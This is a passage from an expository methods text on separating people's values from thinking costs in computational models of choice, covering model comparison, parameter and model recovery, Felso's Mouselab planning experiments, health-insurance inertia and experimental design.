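Another criticism is that a model can predict a person's next choice well but fail to produce a realistic series of choices on its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always repeats the person's last choice will predict most choices correctly, because people usually stay with an option for a while. But when the same model generates the whole series, it never adapts to the change. Centaur adapted only weakly when it ran on its own, and in some runs did not adapt at all.

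The evidence on this point is mixed. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run on its own in a task where people decide whether to explore an unfamiliar option, and it earned and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how choices changed with the number of turns left, and Centaur did not reproduce the human pattern. An analyst with a cost-augmented model should test both how well it predicts a person's next choice and how it behaves when run on its own, since a model that sees a person's previous choices can predict well by relying on that person's habits.

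The most detailed examination so far provides some evidence against the claim about shortcuts. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and used eight of them to test which information mattered in 27 experiments. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by 16 percent. Replacing the details of the options and outcomes with vague phrases such as "some points" made the models worse than guessing, as did removing everything except the earlier choices. On average, these models relied on what people saw and were told, although earlier choices may be enough in some tasks.

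Oh and Gobet also show how much the choice of held-out data matters. For new people in familiar experiments, the eight models' scores differed by only 0.028, so a test on new people alone would have made the models look nearly interchangeable. On 18 new experiments, the scores differed by 0.244. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced the dataset these new experiments came from, a successor 3.5 times as large as the original.

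Other critics object that a model can predict a wide range of behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. Oh and Gobet accept this criticism of their own models and suggest using them to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score that any model could reach given the randomness in people's choices. If a cost-augmented model scores well below the ceiling, it is missing some regularity in the behaviour. A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong about the person's values, because in the travel example the cost-augmented model reaches it in both worlds.

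## Comparing models and checking that the comparison can tell them apart

Sometimes analysts cannot hold data out because there are too few choices to spare or because each choice depends on the ones before it (Wilson and Collins, 2019, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*). They then usually fit every model to all the data and penalize those with more parameters. Before trusting the result, they can test the whole procedure on simulated people, whose costs and values are known.

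### Scores with a penalty for complexity

The most common score is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC:

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability the model gives the recorded choices at its best-fitting parameters. A lower score is better.

Suppose the traveller is offered 500 one-hour trips of quality 1 and 500 two-hour trips of quality 4. These qualities exactly offset his penalties of 1 and 4, so he accepts half of each. The table compares three models of his choices.

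| Model | Parameters | −2 log L | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike grows with the hours | 1 | 1,484.1 | 6.9 | 1,491.0 |
| Dislike grows with the hours, plus a thinking cost for two-hour trips | 2 | 1,386.3 | 13.8 | 1,400.1 |
| Dislike grows with the square of the hours | 1 | 1,386.3 | 6.9 | 1,393.2 |

Adding the thinking cost improves the fit far more than it increases the score's penalty for extra parameters. The third model fits equally well with one fewer parameter, so it scores best. All of these numbers are the same in worlds A and B, but the third model is right only in world A, where the whole penalty is dislike of the journey.

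A *Bayes factor* compares two models by the ratio of their *evidence*. A model's evidence is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the parameter values its prior allows. Half the difference in BIC approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The third model beats the second by 3.5 on this scale, which is a Bayes factor of about 32. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* describes a convention in which a Bayes factor above 20 is strong evidence and one above 150 is very strong.

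In world B, the analyst would therefore have strong evidence for the wrong model, and more data would strengthen that evidence. When two models fit equally well and one has an extra parameter, the Bayes factor implied by BIC favors the simpler model and grows with the square root of the number of choices, so it would reach about 316 after 100,000 choices.

A different score would not solve the problem, because scores like these depend on the choices only through the probabilities that the models assign to them. If two explanations assign the recorded choices the same probability, only the penalty or the prior can separate them. For Ana's 27 searches in 100, a model with no thinking cost and a model with a thinking cost fixed at 3 fit equally well. Each also has one free parameter, her reward, so their BIC is identical.

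### Adding up a group or counting its members

With data from many people, an analyst can compare models for each person or for the group as a whole. *Bayesian model selection maps for group studies* explains that the group comparison adds up the logarithms of everyone's Bayes factors. This is a *fixed-effects* comparison, because it assumes that the same model applies to everyone. A *random-effects* comparison allows different people to follow different models and estimates how common each one is.

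The total evidence across people can favour one model while the evidence for most individuals favours the other. Suppose a complex model scores 3 points worse than a simple one for each of 90 people and 50 points better for each of 10 others, measured in log evidence after any penalty. The total favours the complex model by 10 × 50 − 90 × 3 = 230 points, a Bayes factor of about 10 to the power of 100. But a gap of 3 points is a Bayes factor of about 20, which is strong evidence for the simple model in each of the 90 people.

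The random-effects comparison would estimate that about 90 percent of people follow the simple model. *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers* explains that a few extreme cases matter less in this kind of comparison because the probability that a model produced one person's data cannot exceed 1, however well the model fits that person.

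A complex model can win the group comparison without being the best model for anyone. Suppose one cost explains half of a group of 100 people, and a different cost explains the other half. For each person, a model with both costs scores 5 points worse than the model with only the right cost, because of its extra parameter. The model with only the wrong cost scores 20 points worse. Across the group, the model with both costs loses 500 points, while each simple model loses 1,000 because it has the wrong cost for 50 people. The model with both costs therefore wins, although a simpler model describes each person better.

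The choice of comparison depends on what is being studied. *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* considers the fixed-effects assumption reasonable for basic physiological mechanisms that are unlikely to vary between people. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* rejects it for a study of individual differences. The same objection applies to thinking costs, since people may avoid planning for different reasons.

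Recent work has made the fixed-effects comparison, which assumes one model for everyone, harder to defend. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* describes Piray's warning that this assumption can lead to extremely high false-positive rates. Piray also suggested that many studies using random effects may have too little data to choose between their models. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* accepts the warning about fixed effects, but points out that any calculation of how much data a study needs depends on how large a difference between models the analyst expects.

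### Estimating planning costs from clicks

In Felso's dissertation, the two comparisons give conflicting results. In her version of the Mouselab planning task, the player guides a spider through a web in three steps and gains or loses money at each location the spider visits. Clicking to reveal an amount costs 1 game dollar, and the player can keep clicking until the spider starts to move.

The amounts, which can be gains or losses, are 2 or 4 dollars at the first step, 4 or 8 at the second, and 24 or 48 at the third. A player who knows this should look at the outermost locations first. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* notes that the clicks can distinguish between models of planning that predict the same final decision.

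In Experiment 1, 122 people played 40 rounds and earned a real cent for every 5 game dollars. Felso used only the last 20 rounds, because her model assumes that players already know the possible amounts. Of the 122 players, 74 most often used a strategy close to the best one, looking at the outermost locations first.

The model gives each player five cost weights and a noise parameter:

| Cost weight | What adds to the cost of a click |
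|---|---|
| Effort | Making any click at all |
| Depth | Looking further ahead, with 1, 2 or 3 units for the three steps |
| Distance | Moving the mouse further from the previous click |
| Non-forward search | Clicking on a location before revealing one that leads to it |
| Non-backward search | Clicking on a location before revealing one that follows it, except at the outermost step |

Felso set the rewards herself, and the model assumes that players care about game money at face value. Experiment 1 therefore tests whether costs can explain planning when the rewards are known, not whether the model can infer values.

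She compared 33 models, one for every combination of the five costs (including none of them) and one in which players click at random. At the group level, the model with all five costs fit decisively better than every other model, with a log Bayes factor of at least 156. The model without the effort cost came second and the one without the depth cost came third, but the top three gave a player's next click, or decision to stop, similar average probabilities of 0.374, 0.371 and 0.369. The log Bayes factor is so large because it adds up small differences over thousands of decisions.

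The person-level comparison gave the full model a share of about 1 percent. That figure seems to come almost entirely from the prior, which treats all 33 models as equally common. The expected number of players whom the full model explained best was 0.03 out of 122. The model with only the distance cost came first with about 23 players, and the model with only the effort cost came second with about 20.

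These results also make it unclear whether the costs concern thinking at all. Summed across the person-level figures, models that include the distance cost account for about 77 of the 122 players, compared with about 20 for models that include the depth cost. This suggests that moving the mouse explains more of the variation in planning than the difficulty of looking ahead does. But the person-level comparison was also inconclusive, because the distance-only model had a 58 percent probability of being the most common, well below the 95 percent that researchers often require.

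The full model may have come out best in the group comparison because it was a compromise between players with different costs, as in the invented group above. Felso kept it because she wanted to measure everyone with the same parameters, which was reasonable for that purpose. She also tried using each player's own best model, or a weighted average of all the models, and neither recovered the parameters of simulated players significantly better. But using one model for everyone does not show that everyone has all five costs.

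Felso also fitted the models to 116 people who had played with different amounts of money. In one version the large amounts came at the first step, and in the other all three steps had the same range. The full model again ranked first in the group comparison, with log Bayes factors of about 31 and 48 over the second-best model.

However, the average weight for non-backward search was 4.3 in Experiment 1, where searching backwards is most useful, compared with 1.2 and 2.1 in the other two versions. The players were different people, but a difference this large suggests that the weight partly reflects how useful backward search is, whereas a true thinking cost should stay the same wherever the experimenter puts the money.

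### Running the fitted model on its own

A comparison shows only which candidate model fits best, and all the candidates may be poor. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend a *posterior predictive check*, in which the analyst simulates behaviour from the fitted model and compares it with what people did, using simple measures such as the number of clicks.

Wilson and Collins give an example in which a better fit is misleading. In a simulated task, a picture on the screen indicates which of three actions will be rewarded. One agent ignores the picture and learns only which action is rewarded most often. A second agent uses the picture but chooses more noisily. A model that uses the picture gave higher probabilities to the first agent's choices than to the second's, because the first agent's choices were less noisy. When Wilson and Collins had the model make its own choices, using the parameters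 fitted to the first agent, it learned the task better than that agent had, which showed that the model did not describe how that agent learned.

Felso simulated players with the cost weights she had estimated for the real players, then compared the simulated players' clicks with the real players' clicks. The table shows the correlations between the two groups for her three best models.

| Average number of clicks | All five costs | Without the effort cost | Without the depth cost |
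|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Second step | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Third step | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| All steps | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The simulations capture much of the variation between players, but they do not help to choose between the three models. Felso found no significant differences between the models. The model without a depth cost reproduced the number of clicks at the third step at least as well as the full model, even though a depth cost affects those clicks most.

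(A correlation also shows only that players who clicked more in reality clicked more in the simulation. It would be just as high if every simulated player clicked twice as often as the real one.)

### Costs or values in the Mouselab task

A reviewer suggested to Felso that people might plan less because later or larger rewards matter less to them. She therefore added to the full model a discount factor and a parameter that makes large amounts of money count for less than their face value. If a gain counts as its square root, for example, a gain of 48 dollars is worth about 3.5 times as much to the player as a gain of 4 dollars, instead of 12 times as much.

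These are value parameters, because they describe what the money is worth to the player. They can also explain some of the same behaviour as a depth cost. Suppose that revealing an outermost amount would improve a player's route by 12 dollars on average, and that the click costs 1 dollar. With a depth weight of 3, the click also has a depth cost of 9, so it is worth 12 − 1 − 9 = 2. Another player has no depth cost but gives each later step half the weight of the one before. This player values the improvement at 3 dollars, so the click is again worth 3 − 1 = 2.

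The larger model had a better BIC, with a log Bayes factor of at least 63 over every other model, but its simulations were worse. The correlation for clicks at the third step was 0.23, compared with 0.59 for the cost-only model. Felso kept the cost-only model and suggested studying discounting and curved utility in future work.

Two good reasons support this choice. First, Wilson and Collins also advise against relying on a model that fits well but cannot reproduce the main features of the behaviour, and clicks at the third step are the main sign of looking ahead. Second, true impatience is unlikely in this task because the three steps are very close together and players receive their bonus for the whole game, so they have little reason to prefer money from the first step. Felso suggests that a discount factor might instead reflect doubt about whether the game would continue.

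However, she did not apply the same standard throughout. She chose the full cost model for its BIC, then rejected a model with a better BIC because of its simulations. If she had also used simulations to make the first choice, the full model would have had no advantage over the model without a depth cost.

Poor simulations also do not show that the value parameters are unnecessary. The larger model has eight parameters for each player, including noise, and Felso estimated them from 20 rounds by searching a coarse grid. Some estimates may have been too unreliable for simulation even if players do value large amounts less. When one model fits better and another simulates better, Wilson and Collins take this as a warning that both may be missing something.

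The choice therefore seems justified for describing how people click, but not for concluding that costs rather than values explain short-sighted planning. Comparing the depth weights from both models would be more useful for that question. If a player's depth weight falls to almost zero once the model allows for discounting, the weight may have reflected a lower value placed on later rewards. If it hardly changes, the case for a planning cost is stronger.

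Changing the stakes would also help tell the models apart. In the example above, doubling all the amounts raises the value of the click to 24 − 1 − 9 = 14 for the player with the depth cost, but only to 6 − 1 = 5 for the player who discounts.

### Recovering the parameters

*Parameter recovery* tests whether a fitting method can find known parameter values. The analyst chooses the values, simulates behaviour from the model, fits the same model to the simulated behaviour and compares the estimates with the original values. Wilson and Collins recommend using values in the range that real participants produce, because a method may work well for moderate values and badly for extreme ones.

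They also recommend checking whether the estimates are correlated. If the analyst chose the original values independently, a correlation between the estimates means that a change in one of the model's parameters can offset a change in another, as with Ana's reward and thinking cost.

Felso simulated 122 players, each for 20 rounds, using the parameters she had estimated in Experiment 1. Cost weights could range from 0 to 10.

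| Parameter | Correlation between true and estimated values | Average width of the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.54 | 4.5 |
| Non-forward search | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| Non-backward search | 0.71 | 6.6 |
| Depth | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| Distance | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| Noise | 0.99 | On a different scale |

The intervals contained the true value at least 95 percent of the time for every parameter, so they reflect the uncertainty fairly. But some are wide, and the average interval for non-backward search covers two thirds of the possible range. Felso concludes that the method can distinguish people with very different cost weights but not people with similar ones.

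Felso also doubts how well the task can separate the depth and distance costs, because locations further ahead are also further away on the screen. Someone who rarely clicks on them may dislike thinking ahead or moving the mouse. She proposes a layout in which depth and distance are uncorrelated, or letting players ask for an amount out loud. These changes would address the cause, whereas more rounds with the same layout would mostly make the estimates less noisy.

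### Recovering the model

*Model recovery* tests the comparison itself. The analyst simulates data from each candidate model, runs the usual comparison on each dataset, and records which model wins. This gives the probability that each model wins when a particular model is the true one. With real data, the analyst instead needs the probability that each model is the true one, given which model has won.

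The two can be very different. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of how people choose between two slot machines. The most complex model won only 30 percent of the time when it was the true one, because simpler models often fitted its behaviour nearly as well. But when it did win, there was a 97 percent chance that it was the true model, because it rarely won otherwise. The simplest model, which chooses at random, always won when it was true, yet a win for it meant only a 54 percent chance that it was the true model. (Both figures assume that the five models were equally likely to begin with.)

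A win for the full model, the most complex one, was much less informative in Felso's simulations. When it won, the data were almost equally likely to have come from any of her top three models. One of those has no effort cost and another has no depth cost, so its win is very weak evidence that players have either cost.

In a separate test of ten models that did well in the person-level comparison, most models with several costs were also hard to recover. When the data came from a model with a single cost, the comparison usually identified that model.

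This test differed slightly from the comparison that the full model had won, because Felso simulated 10 rounds per player instead of 20 and used the person-level comparison instead of the group total. The group total might distinguish the top three models better. To find out, she would need to simulate whole groups from each model and count how often the full model wins by 156 points or more when one of its costs is absent.

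Felso kept the full model partly because its parameters had been easy to recover. Parameter recovery shows how accurately the method can measure the five costs if players have all five, but model recovery is needed to show whether the data can reveal which costs they have.

### Simulating people who differ in their values

Even perfect parameter recovery assumes that the model is right, which is why Wilson and Collins call it a best-case scenario. An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. A group of travellers, none of whom has a thinking cost, all dislike a one-hour journey by 1 point but differ in how much they dislike a two-hour journey. An analyst fits the model in which dislike grows in proportion to the hours and a two-hour journey may also have a thinking cost.

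| | Traveller 1 | Traveller 2 | Traveller 3 | Traveller 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dislike of a two-hour journey | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| True thinking cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred dislike of a two-hour journey | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inferred thinking cost | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.7 |

The analyst would conclude that the travellers have identical values and differ only in how hard they find planning, when in fact they find planning equally hard and differ only in their values. Parameter recovery would not reveal the error, because travellers simulated from the analyst's model really would have those thinking costs, and the method would recover them accurately.

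The analyst needs to simulate people from a different model, in which values vary and costs do not. Felso already had everything she needed for such a test:

1. Simulate players who have no depth cost but discount later steps or give less weight to large amounts, using a realistic range of values.
2. Fit the cost-only model to their clicks.
3. Compare the estimated depth weights with those of the real players, which averaged 1.2 in Experiment 1.
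4. Repeat the test in reverse, by simulating players with a depth cost and fitting a model that allows only for discounting and curved utility.

If the simulated players' depth weights were as large and varied as the real players', the real weights would not be evidence that real players find it costly to look ahead. If the simulated weights stayed close to zero, the analyst could rule out that discounting was being mistaken for a depth cost. The result is hard to predict. A discount factor and a depth cost can have the same effect on one click but may differ across the web's many clicks, and the other four cost weights could account for part of that difference.

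For a model that infers rewards as well as costs, the analyst should also measure the error in the inferred rewards. That would directly test how accurately the model recovers values, at least for the kinds of people the analyst simulated.

Wilson and Collins did a similar test on a simpler problem. They simulated agents that learned which of two options gave higher rewards but also had a preference for the option on the left. A model without this preference gave poor estimates of how fast the agents learned and how random their choices were. Adding the preference made both estimates much more accurate.

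This is good evidence that an extra parameter can improve the estimates of the others. The parameter helped because a preference for the left has its own effect on behaviour. The agent favours the left whether or not the left gives more reward. A thinking cost will help in the same way only if it affects behaviour in a way that values could not.

### Estimating attention when the rewards are known

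Banerjee and colleagues used parameter recovery to test their attention-aware inverse planning, which estimates what a driver tends to notice or ignore. They tested it in a realistic driving simulator as well as on the simpler grid with ice and traffic cones. For the simulator, they chose 10 scenes from recordings of real traffic, such as merging onto a highway. They then simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention, such as a tendency to notice vehicles that were getting closer. Each simulated driver attended to one other vehicle in each scene.

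The method recovered these habits well from 80 short drives per driver, or 12 minutes of driving. In tests with 1.5 to 75 minutes of driving, the error stopped falling at about 12 minutes. The researchers estimated the attention of only simulated drivers, though the other vehicles followed the recorded movements of real traffic.

As in the grid, the researchers gave the method the true rewards. The results therefore show that it can recover habits of attention when the analyst already knows what the driver wants and how attention works, but not that it can tell a habit of attention from a preference.

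The comparison with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning tested only whether a liking for ice could explain the routes of a driver who overlooks it. The reverse test would simulate drivers who notice everything but enjoy driving on ice, then fit the attention model with its usual rewards. That model has no term for enjoying ice, so it might explain these drivers' routes as a failure to notice the ice.

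An analyst might be able to tell a driver who overlooks ice from one who enjoys it, because only the second can plan around the risk of skidding. But the difference would show only in scenes where skidding affects which route is best, so the analyst would need to include enough of those.

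## Changing the cost of thinking while values stay fixed

Simulations can show whether a method recovers the costs and values that an analyst built into artificial people. To test the method on real people, the analyst can run an experiment that makes thinking easier or harder without changing what they value. If the cost parameter measures a thinking cost, its estimate should change while the inferred rewards stay the same. The analyst can also change the stakes by a known amount, for example by doubling every prize. The inferred rewards should then double while the cost parameter stays the same.

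An estimate that moves when it should stay put is a sign of misattribution. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues found a clear case involving the *compromise effect*, people's tendency to choose options near the middle of a list. They asked people to choose between gambles and varied which gambles were in the middle. A model without the compromise effect inferred different attitudes to risk from different lists. When they added the effect to the model, the inferred attitudes stopped depending on the list. The compromise effect isn't a thinking cost, but the same reasoning applies to one. (Stability is necessary, not sufficient, since a model could make the same mistake about every list.)

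### A finished plan for the traveller

In the travel example, the two-hour trip's penalty of 4 is all dislike in world A, but half of it is thinking cost in world B. Suppose a helper gives the traveller a finished plan for a two-hour trip of quality 3, which removes any thinking cost. The traveller's chance of going rises from 27 to 73 percent in world B and stays at 27 percent in world A.

The analyst could distinguish the two worlds with a small number of such offers. The traveller is 2.7 times as likely to accept each offer in world B as in world A, and 2.7 times as likely to refuse it in world A as in world B. If the analyst picks world B when the traveller accepts more than half of the offers, and world A otherwise, the answer would be right about 95 percent of the time with 11 offers and about 99 percent with 21.

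The truth may also lie between the two worlds, and the analyst would need more offers to measure it. If he accepts 27 out of 100 offers, the analyst can estimate his dislike of a two-hour journey at between about 3.6 and 4.4.

As with Ana's table of rival offers, the analyst needs to know how much work the help saves. If the plan removed only half of the thinking cost in world B, the traveller would go 50 percent of the time, and an analyst who believed the plan was complete would estimate the traveller's dislike at 3 instead of 2.

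### Raising the stakes

To tell the two worlds apart, the analyst needs to multiply the reward while the thinking cost stays the same. Paying the traveller to take two-hour trips doesn't help, because it raises his log-odds by the same amount in both worlds.

Now suppose one plan covers two identical trips, which the traveller must accept or refuse together. In world A, the pair is worth 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, and he accepts 12 percent of the time. In world B, the pair is worth 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. He plans only once, so subtracting the thinking cost of 2 leaves 0, and he accepts 50 percent of the time.

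Higher stakes can also make people choose more carefully. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, studied 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school. Each student made 55 choices between gambles for real money, with some choices in a simple format and others in a more complex one. The students made more careless errors when the format was complex, when less money depended on the choice, and when they were tired.

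Their model gives each student a level of risk aversion and a chance of making enough effort to choose accordingly. That chance depends on the task's difficulty and the stakes. Leaving effort out of the model changed the median student's estimated risk aversion by about 50 percent on the complex tasks but made little difference on the simple ones.

Carelessness can distort how people's values appear in their choices. Suppose a student prefers the safer gamble in 90% of choices. If she picks at random 40% of the time because she isn't paying attention, she will choose the safer gamble about 74% of the time and look bolder than she is. An equally careless student who prefers the safer gamble in only 10% of choices would choose it about 26% of the time and look more cautious than she is. Repeating the test would not help, because both students would be just as careless again.

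The estimates also predicted the students' choices in separate tasks with more than two gambles, including the direction in which carelessness would distort them. This is good evidence that the effort parameter measures something real. The evidence about risk aversion is weaker, because the 50 percent figure is the difference between two models' estimates and nobody knows the students' true attitudes. If students really become more cautious when more money is at stake, the model might also wrongly attribute some of that change to effort.

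### Waiting times in the Mouselab task

Felso tested her cost weights by making planning more expensive in the Mouselab task. In her second experiment, players had to wait after each click, supposedly because the device that revealed the amounts needed to recharge. The wait in seconds was

wait = a × depth + b

where depth is 1, 2 or 3 steps ahead. Felso randomly assigned each player a value of a (0, 2, 5 or 10) and a value of b (2, 5 or 10), which made 12 conditions. With a = 5 and b = 2, for example, a player waited 7 seconds after looking one step ahead, 12 seconds after two steps and 17 seconds after three. She did not tell players how long the waits would be, so they had to learn from experience.

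She recruited 420 people online, of whom 335 finished the experiment and passed a quiz on the rules. Each played 20 practice rounds with waits, then two sets of 15 rounds, one with waits and one without, in an order that varied between players. The table compares these two sets.

| Average | Without waits | With waits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Share of clicks on the outermost locations | 75% | 57% |
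| Estimated depth weight | 1.07 | 1.61 |
| Estimated effort weight | 1.78 | 4.01 |

The depth manipulation worked much as intended. Players with longer waits per step clicked less on the outermost locations (correlation −0.33), but the same players showed no such pattern in the rounds without waits.

The effort manipulation worked only in part. Players clicked less than half as often when they had to wait, and the estimated effort weight more than doubled. But players assigned a longer fixed wait did not click noticeably less than players assigned a shorter one. The effort weight therefore depended on whether players had to wait, but did not track how long a wait they were assigned.

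Felso's abstract reports that the depth weight "can be reliably recovered for around 70% of people". That figure is the accuracy of a two-way classification, which she reached in three steps:

1. She used a regression to predict each player's assigned depth cost, a, from all six estimated parameters in both sets of rounds and the order of the rounds.
2. She chose a cut-off that sorted players into those with a high assigned cost and those with a low one.
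3. She calculated the share of each group that the cut-off sorted correctly and averaged the two shares.

The result was 70 percent for the depth cost and 51 percent for the effort cost. Tossing a coin would score 50 percent.

Predicting the size of the assigned depth cost was much harder. The regression explained 13 percent of its variation, and a simpler one that used only the depth weights from the two sets of rounds explained 2 percent. On new players, the typical error (root mean square) was 3.97 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with about 3.8 for guessing the average every time. However, Felso also reports a test in which the predictions did significantly better than guessing the average, so they probably contain some information. As in her simulations, the method could distinguish only coarse differences in cost.

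Some parameters also changed when they should have stayed the same. The estimated cost of moving the mouse was higher in the rounds with waits, although the distances on the screen had not changed. Players' choices also became noisier. Because other parameters picked up part of the effect of the waits, an analyst who looked only at the depth weight would miss that part.

The experiment is therefore modest evidence that the method can detect a cost that increases with planning depth. It does not show that the depth weight measures mental effort when there are no waits, because waiting 17 seconds is tedious but does not make it harder to compare routes.

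Like her first experiment, this one does not test whether the model can infer values, because the rewards were supplied to it. Her data could support such a test if she fitted her larger model, which has parameters for discounting and for the value of large amounts of money. The money was the same with and without waits, so these parameters should be the same too. If the fitted discounting of later rewards were steeper when the waits were longer, the larger model would be misclassifying a cost as a value.

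### A forced choice of health insurance

A change in an employer's rules can serve a similar purpose outside the laboratory. One large American employer replaced its menu of health plans and required every employee to choose a new plan. Over the next two years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even though prices changed substantially. Three of the plans covered the same doctors and treatments and differed mainly in their financial terms.

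The forced choice measures how much employees would pay to avoid risk. If staying in a plan had no special advantage, employees should have applied the same preferences to the new prices, and many should have switched. The savings they passed up imply that switching cost the average employee about $2,000. With this cost in the model, employees seem only slightly averse to risk. The average employee would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing about $95.

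*Health Insurance for "Humans"* (Handel and Kolstad, 2013) shows how much ignoring inertia can change an analyst's conclusions. It studies a different firm, whose more than 50,000 employees chose between a comprehensive plan and a cheaper one that covered less of their medical bills. New employees had no existing plan to keep, so the paper estimates inertia by comparing their choices with those of other employees.

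The average employee would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a gamble with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing the amount in the table's second column. The third column gives the estimated harm from the extra financial risk if the firm moved everyone to the cheaper plan.

| What the model includes | Loss in the gamble | Harm per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to risk, without inertia | $367 | $511 |
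| Inertia as well | $812 | $148 |
| Information gaps and hassle as well | $913 | $62 |

Someone indifferent to risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000. The model without inertia makes employees look very afraid of risk because it treats staying in the comprehensive plan as a wish for protection. The estimate of risk aversion in the last row also draws on a survey of what employees knew about their plans. Reassuringly, Handel and Kolstad report that this estimate hardly changed when they modelled inertia differently. They also warn that in other settings, adding such frictions could raise the estimate instead of lowering it.

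Inertia is not always a thinking cost, however. *Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market* identifies three causes of inertia in California's insurance marketplace: inattention, the hassle of switching, and a wish to keep seeing the same doctors. The last is a value, as Ana's loyalty to her supplier would be.

The employer with the forced choice is a cleaner test here, because employees could move between the three plans without changing doctors. Inattention is also unlikely to explain all of their inertia. Employees who insured their families had about three times as much money at stake as single employees, but their switching cost was only about 1.4 times as large. If employees had stayed only because they hadn't looked at the alternatives, the apparent switching cost would have grown in proportion to the money they gave up.

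Another limitation of a forced choice is that people still have to compare plans, even though the default is gone. SciPod's *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, a popular summary of research by the economist Ariel Pakes, says that economists often assume a person's first choice reflects only their preferences. It warns that such assumptions are often unrealistic and can seriously distort the results.

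The forced choice itself may be an example. Single employees avoided the one plan of the three that came with a special savings account, as if it were about $2,900 worse than its financial terms implied. They may have disliked such accounts, or not wanted to work out how they operated. A model that assumes that choice involved no thinking costs would count the whole amount as a preference.

### Choosing informative tasks in advance

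An analyst who can design the experiment can estimate beforehand how much each possible task would reveal. A common measure is the *expected information gain*:

EIG(task) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | data)]

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, and H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain after seeing the data, averaged over all the data the task might produce. For two equally likely possibilities, such as world A and world B, the entropy starts at 1 bit.

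Asking the traveller to plan another two-hour trip himself has an expected gain of 0 bits, because he behaves the same way in both worlds. Offering him a finished plan for a trip of quality 3 has an expected gain of 0.16 bits. If the trip has quality 6, he accepts 88 percent of the time in world A and 98 percent in world B, and the expected gain is 0.03 bits. The analyst should therefore offer trips that the traveller would probably take in one world and refuse in the other.

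In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to the Mouselab task. They simulated players who looked 1, 2 or 3 steps ahead and could remember only the last two amounts they had uncovered. The players faced branching routes of different lengths, and the analyst had to infer how far ahead each player looked. The table gives the results for routes that split in two at every step.

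| Steps in the route | Expected information gain | Correct, main simulations | Correct, smaller test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.258 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.394 | 65% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.495 | 69% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.522 | 72% | 67% |

Accuracy on two-step routes was 33 percent, no better than guessing, so these routes were useless for this purpose. Longer routes were more informative because players with different planning horizons had more opportunities to behave differently.

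Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most informative task is not always the best one for recovering the parameters, citing the smaller test, in which five-step routes did better than six-step ones. That evidence is weak. Every score in that column is a multiple of one third, as it would be if the test used one simulated dataset for each of the three planning horizons. The gap between 67 and 100 percent would then reflect a single dataset. In the main simulations, the more informative routes gave more accurate results throughout.

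They also tried to infer planning horizon and memory together, with six possible combinations. Using two-step routes, they correctly identified every player with the shortest horizon and the smaller memory, which they attribute to simple strategies being easy to recognize in small tasks. But overall accuracy for two-step routes was one in six, so a method that always chose that combination would get the same results.

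In the study, three-step routes gave the most information *per click* for four of the six combinations, so an analyst who expects participants to tire may do better with more rounds of a shorter task.

Calculating the expected gain exactly is slow, so Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. For the joint inference, the network and the simple rule of preferring longer routes both ranked the tasks in the same order as the exact calculation. Dubey and colleagues note that such a rule may fail with a wider range of tasks.

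All of these simulations fixed the rewards and the price of a click, so they show how to choose tasks for measuring planning horizon and memory, but not values. To choose tasks for measuring values, an analyst would have to treat the rewards as unknown too and calculate the information gain for the rewards alone. Otherwise a task could score well by revealing a lot about planning but nothing about what the person wants.

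### How such experiments can mislead

The information gain calculation also assumes that the intervention does only what the analyst intended. A finished plan might make the trip itself better, for example because the helper knows good restaurants. If that adds 2 points to the quality of the trip, the traveller's log-odds in world A rise from −1 to 1. He then goes 73 percent of the time, as in world B, and the analyst wrongly concludes that planning was keeping him from going.

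One-hour trips can help show whether the helper's plans change how much he values trips, because they need no planning in either world. If the plans only save thinking, he should take one-hour trips as often as before, but if they make trips more enjoyable, he should take more of them. Some people, though, enjoy planning their holidays and would value a trip less if somebody else arranged it.

The offer of a plan may also remind the traveller of a trip he had forgotten. To separate the effect of the reminder from that of the help, the analyst could sometimes mention the trip without providing a plan. Forcing people to choose insurance has the same side effect, since it makes them look at the options.

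Mood is harder to control. Waiting for a device to recharge may annoy players, and annoyed players may care less about winning, so their values in the game would change along with their thinking costs. Felso also cites research by Heller and colleagues (2018) in which stress affected how people with more depressive symptoms made decisions. A stressful intervention could therefore change some people's planning more than others', even if it added the same cost for everyone.

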